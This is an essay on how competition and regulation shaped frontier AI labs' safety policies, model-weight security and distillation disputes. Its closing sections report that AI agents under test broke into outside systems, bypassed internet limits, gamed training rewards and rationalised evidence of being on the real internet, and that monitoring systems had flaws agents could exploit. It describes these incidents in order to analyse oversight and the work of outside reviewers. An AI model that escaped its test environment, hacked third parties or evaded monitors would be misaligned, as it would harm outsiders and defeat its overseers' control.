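By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In an announcement that MarketNews reposted, Anthropic claimed that its policy had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones.

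Governments were also asking for similar policies. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates OpenAI's reply to 26 October and notes that OpenAI was already developing a Preparedness Framework. The reply came five weeks after Anthropic's policy and six days before the summit, so the timing is consistent with pressure from either a rival or governments.

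OpenAI gave both explanations in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December. The company presented the framework as one way of meeting its July commitments and credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies.

The timing of the later policies points more clearly to the influence of governments. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, for the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and xAI all released a policy or a draft that February. They had not followed Anthropic's example for more than sixteen months, but they acted within days of an official deadline. GovAI counts 12 companies with such policies, including Anthropic, so at least four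 of the original 16 signatories still had none.

The contents of the policies are better evidence that close rivals imitated each other. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's policy. In another footnote, it credited Meta, whose framework was two months old, with some of the criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

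The Seoul commitments also called for thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop if the risk stayed too high, all of which Anthropic had already published. Governments seem to have set the timetable, while Anthropic provided much of the structure for the policies. If so, Anthropic influenced the slower companies mainly by giving governments an example of what to ask for. There is little sign that those companies feared losing customers to Anthropic.

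### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell proposed three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike, even when the resemblance doesn't make them work better. The first is coercion by governments and others on whom an organisation depends. The second is imitation, in which managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that looks successful. The third is professional norms, which spread as people with the same training and networks move between employers.

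Legal requirements on AI labs have become much stronger since 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices met that law and the European Union's code of practice. According to GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU had built on the labs' voluntary frameworks. That is a success for Anthropic, because legislators find it easier to require what a leading company already does, but it owes more to lobbying and example than to competition.

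Professional norms partly explain why the policies have a similar form. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that METR first proposed Responsible Scaling Policies, and that OpenAI had also drawn on risk-management standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the US standards institute, NIST. METR (2025) published a framework document organized to match the EU's code, with one heading for who is responsible for risk and another for allocating enough resources. METR doesn't build frontier models, so it presumably wrote the document for companies that do. Researchers who move between the labs also take the same vocabulary with them.

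DiMaggio and Powell thought organizations were most likely to imitate one another when they were unsure what works. AI labs choosing a safety policy are in that position, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work. Twelve companies with similar policies may have found a good method or copied one company's first guess, so there is reason for caution in treating the number of adopters as evidence that a policy works.

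### Which policies had people and power behind them

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. When a structure gets in the way of daily work, managers keep it on paper by making its goals vague, avoiding inspection and trusting staff to do the right thing. They called this decoupling. A company that publishes a policy to meet a deadline has an obvious motive to do this, because having the policy is enough to meet the deadline.

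xAI comes closest to the pattern. It published a draft for the Paris summit in February 2025, missed its own three-month target for a final version, and released Grok 4 in July without a system card. It finished the policy in August. For those months, nothing public suggests that the draft governed the release of its most important product.

Anthropic did more to implement its policy. It created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and monitors whether the work gets enough resources. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic could report it only because someone was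 tracking the schedule. The judgment that these lapses carried minimal risk was Anthropic's own.

Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between them from three months to six. It argued that the old schedule had led to rushed work, which is plausible, but the longer interval also meant that a model could improve more between full tests. Anthropic relaxed another requirement in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to protect against, and later that month the company put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. The policy governed the release, but Anthropic could edit the policy shortly before it had to comply.

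Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reach the conclusion in their title by examining what the framework requires and what it merely allows. Their analysis covers the framework's wording, and OpenAI can do more than the wording requires.

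OpenAI has applied the framework at least once when doing so was burdensome. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. The classification required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards to its flagship product. If the framework had been only for show, management could have concluded that the evidence fell just short.

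By then OpenAI was also committing resources to the policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had started to rewrite the framework in August, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That is a large overhead for a company short of computing power. But OpenAI accepted it after its own agents had broken into another company, so it isn't evidence that a rival's better policy had shamed OpenAI into acting.

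### "We may adjust our requirements"

The labs also wrote exceptions into their policies in case a competitor proved less careful. The best known is OpenAI's, from April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

The full clause is stricter than the short version. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a competitor has developed or released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

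Anthropic wrote such an exception before OpenAI did. A footnote in version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. This wording was looser than OpenAI's because it could apply even if no competitor had released anything dangerous.

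Meta's policy has a similar result because its thresholds depend on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. Read literally, this standard lets Meta release a model with fewer precautions once a competitor's model offers the same help. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's criteria but avoided this problem, at least for biological weapons, by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when a rival releases a new model.

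The case for such exceptions is that one careful lab achieves little if a criminal can use another lab's model. Suppose someone seeking help with a weapon tries both OpenAI's model and a rival's, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently. If OpenAI's fail 1% of the time and the rival's 95%, the person gets help 95.05% of the time. Weakening OpenAI's safeguards until they fail 10% of the time raises this only to 95.5%. But if the rival's safeguards fail half the time, the same change raises the figure from 50.5% to 55%. The argument therefore holds only when the rival has almost no safeguards.

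The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. A criminal needs only one model that will help, so a second adds little danger. But a model that does harm by itself, for instance by escaping its developer's control, adds a danger that no rival's model has already created. OpenAI's clause covers weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement without distinguishing between these kinds of danger, although the condition about overall risk should in principle account for the difference.

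OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what its competitors were doing, because labs keep many of their safeguards secret, partly to protect them from attackers. When Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for common standards in late 2026, the company said it had paused training without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Without that knowledge, OpenAI can't honestly claim to meet the first condition of its own clause.

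In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players became more likely to choose Unsafe after an opponent had done so. Under the labs' written exceptions, managers may respond in the same way. OpenAI's last condition limits the damage, because if two developers each promise to remain more protective than the other, neither can use the exception first. But a third developer that has promised nothing could still lead both to lower their protections to just above its own.

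### Anthropic gives up the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer included the unconditional promise to pause. The new version described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research or work for the public benefit. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

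Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that, with AI advancing so rapidly, the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. Semafor reported that a board member defended it as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about whether any one company could slow down.

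This is some of the most direct evidence that competition has eroded part of a lab's safety capacity, because the people who made the decision named competitors as a reason. Anthropic's other reasons, according to MarketNews's summary of its announcement, included that the danger thresholds had turned out blurrier than expected, that regulation was moving slowly and that a single company could hardly meet the requirements for the highest safety levels. Blaming competitors is also more comfortable for a company than admitting that it would rather not stop.

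The timing gives some support to a less generous reading. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing it would have triggered new duties, so the promise was beginning to look harder to keep. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones take over, "has not yet arisen".

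The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Some of Anthropic's employees had presumably chosen it over other labs partly for its commitments. Critics can also use the board member's image to argue the opposite, since Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would be tempted. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are ahead, which is when Anthropic has now decided that it can't be expected to keep one.

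GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic. Its analysts thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, and they added that the net effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how its competitors reacted. They are right that little was lost if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway. But nobody outside the company can know that it would have, and a promise is harder to break when it is public.

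The rewrite also weakens the race-to-the-top argument. After two and a half years and eleven imitators, Anthropic did not trust its rivals' caution enough to keep its own pledge. It had persuaded them to publish policies but, by its own reasoning, not to accept the disadvantages of a pause.

Version 3.0 still includes some promises to delay, which depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

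| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
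| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though the policy doesn't state it, and it describes the industry of 2026 fairly well. Leading models stayed ahead for a median of seven weeks, and the Future of Life Institute's safety grades ranged from C+ to F. Anthropic's promises are strongest when it has a comfortable lead, which is when competitive pressure is lowest by Dafoe's definition. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the strongest team likewise takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

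In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a safe pace if each slows down when the other does and can quickly see when the other stops doing so. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a useful step towards such an arrangement. However, one careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its competitors are being careful.

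Some readers took version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* to mean that the company would no longer pause at all, so in April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. A later version added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy doesn't list. Every company is free to pause, so this adds little to the written commitment. Still, both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some training in 2026, which suggests that a policy's text is a poor guide to what a lab will do when it is alarmed by a risk.

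### More administration, weaker promise

Anthropic gave up the pause but took on a good deal of new administrative work. It has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for improving its security, safeguards and alignment research, and grade its own progress. Anthropic describes these as goals rather than "hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to reach them. Its reason for having a roadmap is that safety work often requires several teams to make sacrifices and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In other words, Anthropic expects competition to crowd out this work and hopes that public goals will protect it.

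By April Anthropic had achieved two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy compared with finishing the projects, but Anthropic then set more detailed ones.

It also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, explain why the benefits justify the remaining danger, and disclose where the company departed from its earlier practices or missed its Roadmap goals. Internal specialists draft the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

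Anthropic made the argument about rivals harder to use in these reports. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to press for regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must then explicitly approve the report. Anthropic's clause requires more people to agree than OpenAI's, which sets stricter conditions on the safeguards themselves.

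Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism of the company as long as they don't reveal its confidential information. Anthropic must also commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but this check doesn't assess whether its models were safe.

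Later versions strengthened some checks and weakened others. Since the end of April, the trustees have been able to demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But version 3.0 promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, while the later edition guarantees them only to at least 200 people. That could be about 7% of a workforce of 3,000, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The later edition also dropped the requirement that the internal critics be separate from the people who wrote the report. If fear of leaks explains the smaller readership, commercial secrecy has again reduced the number of employees who can check the company's reasoning.

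Law probably explains part of this growth in administration. California's act rewards published frameworks and reports but lets each company decide how strong its framework should be. Because companies must follow what they publish, the act may also discourage bold promises. Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in separate documents, so the act can't fully explain why it dropped the pause. OpenAI's outside assessors have a similar origin. The company connected their work to its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

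## Security against theft of models

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists security for model weights among the elements they share. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A lab would probably pay for this security even if it had never published a policy, because a theft would hurt the lab itself.

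*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A rival with stolen weights would pay only to run the model, and the owner would lose its lead.

If the building hypothesis holds for any part of safety capacity, it should hold for security. In the invented contest between speed and safety, security would have a higher *b* than most safety work, because preventing theft helps a developer stay ahead of competitors. Preventing theft also benefits the public, since a thief could run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

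Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, doubts that self-interest will lead AI companies to invest enough in security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that the companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property but bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems. For example, if a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A lab also puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its rivals don't.

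Suppose a lab could spend $300 million to cut the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion, the protection is worth $200 million to the lab and $1.2 billion to society. A lab acting only in its own interest would not buy it, but would buy the same protection for less than $200 million. Self-interest therefore leads the lab to invest in some security, but less than the public needs.

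### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it asks of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic staff training and standard security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Qualified security staff always available; outside reviews |
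| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access to the weights; a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | A security team with the power to refuse compromises; leak prevention ahead of other goals |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Security ahead of keeping the service running; probably help from national security agencies |

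SL4 requires a lab to give its security team authority as well as staff and equipment. A team that can resist pressure from the rest of the company has much the same power as a review board that can delay a release.

RAND warned that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts disagreed most about these two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

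The labs' public claims are mostly about the lower security levels. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2. The post describes the claim as credible but SL2 as inadequate for the misuse risk of current models. xAI claimed it could prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which would be close to SL3. The post describes xAI's claim as very implausible. Nevo found no commitment by OpenAI to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

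Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, partly to protect its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its existing model didn't require them, but that the company expected that an upcoming model might. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under the standard. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to different scales, and SL3 covers insiders, while ASL-3 no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

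A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with help from frontier labs and government partners, appeared in May 2026. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and organisational skills that labs must plan years ahead. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely without government support. Because the lead in capability changes every few weeks, lab managers have a reason to postpone such long-term work.

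The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful companies would be rushing ahead. Anthropic later used the same reasoning when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Competition therefore gives labs a reason to stop ordinary thieves, but discourages them from building the protection that would take longest.

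### OpenAI after DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. That July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

OpenAI vetted its staff more strictly and put projects in "tents", meaning employees could discuss a project only with colleagues admitted to it. It hired Dane Stuckey, formerly of the software company Palantir, as chief information security officer, and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board.

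OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces a newspaper's finding that OpenAI's security work began in 2024 and accelerated after DeepSeek's release, so the release can't have prompted all of it. OpenAI had already restricted information about its o1 model to approved staff that year, a practice called tenting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that the company described the changes as part of a broader investment, not a response to any one incident, and that US officials had also been warning about foreign industrial espionage.

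The measures also don't address the complaint, since tents and staff vetting don't stop a rival from querying a model that any customer can use. A more likely explanation is that R1 showed how close the competition was, which made OpenAI's unreleased work more valuable. That would still be an effect of rivalry, although the warnings about espionage make it hard to know how large.

The extra security slowed down OpenAI's staff. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The company apparently thought protecting its secrets was worth some delay, even in a close race.

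### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges with its models by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If rivals can copy that quickly, a lab has less time to profit from each lead.

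These are Anthropic's own figures, and it had other reasons to publish them. It supports American export controls on advanced chips, and in the post it cites distillation as a reason to keep them. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. SiliconANGLE had found OpenAI's earlier complaint somewhat ironic, since OpenAI trains on vast amounts of other people's data from the internet, often without direct permission.

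Anthropic responded by building systems to detect distillation and by sharing technical evidence with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Competitors have a reason to cooperate here, because someone who is cut off from one lab's model can copy another's. Nuclear reactor operators had a similar shared interest when they set up INPO.

Anthropic also argued that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so preventing distillation reduces misuse as well as protecting its business. This is plausible, since some safeguards are filters separate from the model, and training on the model's answers would not reproduce them. But a lab would have good commercial reasons to stop distillation even if the copies were safe.

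### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

The largest known transfer of staff to this kind of work took place at Anthropic in 2026. According to Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences in early April. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

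The engineers' move can't have been a response to Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because most teams had finished by early summer. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) put the start of the move in early April, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also gave April. Anthropic itself dates only the wider effort. The order of events is easy to mistake because the August post covers both subjects and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported the move without its date.

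Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its old monitoring methods, and its computing infrastructure was expanding quickly. Anthropic did not mention competitors in any of them, although rivalry probably contributed to the growth behind all three.

Embarrassment may also have played a part. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two mistakes in March 2026, when Anthropic revealed information about Mythos earlier than intended and then exposed the source code of its coding tool. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The March mistakes came just before the company-wide effort, but Anthropic didn't connect them to it in its August post.

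The transfer involved 150 people, about 5% of Anthropic's employees and more than the 119 full-time safety staff in Glass.ai's rough count. Some of the 150 worked on reliability or privacy, but the comparison suggests that a lab can quickly find people for work that management considers urgent.

Anthropic declined to promise that it would pause training if its rivals continued. About six weeks later, it stopped most of its product development to work on security, without any promise from its rivals. A pause in training would mainly have protected other people, so the two decisions are consistent if management thought the security work protected the company's own position.

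Most of those who moved were to return to their old jobs, so the transfer doesn't show that Anthropic built a larger permanent security staff. But the company kept the improved systems, such as tighter limits on access to the weights. It admits that the effort missed its evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran.

### What security leaves undone

Protecting a model from theft does little to make it behave safely. A lab could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that deceives its users. Anthropic had to address its models' behaviour separately. In April, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because many had faults, including some that rewarded cheating. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

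Security and safety work overlap somewhat, because controls that stop a thief from taking data out of a lab's computers may also stop a model from getting out. Those controls limit the damage a badly behaved model can do, but they don't fix what causes the bad behavior.

A lab also has to protect its methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that someone can pass on a useful method in a brief conversation. It therefore recommends limiting each part of this knowledge to the employees who need it. At the highest levels of protection, this could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

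Competitors may want a lab's training methods more than its model weights. The leading model changes so often that stolen weights would soon be out of date, while a better training method could improve every later model. If so, commercial rivalry pushes labs to guard their methods, which is the kind of security that most restricts what their own safety staff can know. It also most restricts whom those staff can safely talk to, as in the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers.

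Anthropic withholds parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* from the public to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get the full version. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders can't check whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

Fear of distillation could also limit what evaluators see. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of asking Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, and Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Safety testers want to read the same reasoning. A lab that hides this reasoning from customers could still show it to testers under a confidentiality agreement, but only if the lab trusts them.

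Sharing a secret with a few outside assessors need not add much risk of a leak. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. If 200 employees know it, the chance of a leak that year is 18.1%, and adding six assessors raises it to 18.6%. If only 30 employees know it, the same six assessors raise the chance from 3.0% to 3.5%. The increase is about half a percentage point in both cases, but in the second it raises the total risk by almost a fifth. A lab's security team can therefore argue against letting assessors in more easily when fewer employees know the secret.

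RAND's recommendations show that a lab can give some outsiders access and still have good security. At SL3, RAND recommends that an elite external team test a lab's defences, with access to their design and code. A lab has good reason to welcome such a team, because any weakness it finds could have lost the company its lead. Safety assessors need similar trust, but labs have less reason to welcome them because their findings may delay a product.

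## The agent break-ins of 2026 and what the labs built afterwards

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as web browsers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic found four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests, one of them in January. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case involving an Anthropic model.

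The break-ins gave both leading labs strong reasons to spend more on safety while the race between them was still close.

### What the labs stopped

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the post that Anthropic published on 31 August. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks, which engineers call environments, and earns rewards for success.

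| 2026 | Lab | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Threw away recent training of Claude Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards | Lost three days of work |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its main training environments | About a month |
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly, others only after changes |
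| August | Anthropic | Outside security tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Resumed by 31 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that fell short of new security rules | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
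| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI paused training of its top models in September after an agent got past limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date of the company's largest run. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* relays The Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

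Anthropic's first two stoppages can't have been reactions to the break-ins, because it didn't know about any yet. Anthropic said the April freeze happened because it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the faulty ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and the reviewers couldn't keep up. Some runs had also accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

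Anthropic had kept its checks in place, but its training had outgrown them, with much the same effect as cutting them. During the freeze it rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass the new review before going back into training. Even then, reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic didn't blame competitors for the backlog, though a lab with no close rivals would have had less reason to add environments so quickly.

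The summer pauses were partial and short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that both labs were slowing some of their work and neither was stopping. Two weeks is a little over a quarter of the seven weeks that a typical leading model stays on top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow work on Astra, and began to release the model on 3 September, 27 days later. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October, but GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by November, so customers waited less than two months longer than planned for a new version.

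### What they built, and who has checked it

Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and use of models with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers every use of tools.

In the new system, simple detectors continuously monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems likely to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

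That last rule probably adds more to OpenAI's safety capacity than the software does. Because stopping is the default, staff don't need to persuade a manager that the danger is real, and a doubtful alert can stop a training run, at least on paper.

The 20% overhead applies only to the computing power that runs the monitored models, so if they used 40% of the company's total, monitoring would take another 8%. OpenAI also wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that safety and alignment work would be first to move to the new secure environments. The Superalignment team had complained of a shortage of computing power two years earlier, so putting safety work first is a notable change of priorities, if OpenAI keeps to it.

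METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to check part of its monitoring system. They found several weaknesses, including some that agents could have used to avoid monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Their review is good evidence that the old system had weaknesses, but it can't show much about how well the new one works. The cost estimate and the length of the pauses are OpenAI's own claims.

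OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is most useful when someone outside the team that wrote it can challenge the evidence. Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, will be able to read some of OpenAI's safety-case documents.

Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a person when the model tries to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. Its break-ins had happened in environments that an outside partner built, so better security at Anthropic alone wouldn't have prevented them.

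Anthropic has since corrected its account twice. In July it searched about 141,000 test records, found three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by its models. It later reported that staff gathering material for METR in August had noticed a set of records that the search had missed. Those records contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

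Anthropic also withdrew its description of what had gone wrong. After closer study, it concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Some of the company's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated.

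These findings are more credible than a lab's praise of its own safeguards because they embarrass Anthropic. The fourth incident also shows one way outside review can help before it begins, since staff found the missing records while preparing material for someone else to review.

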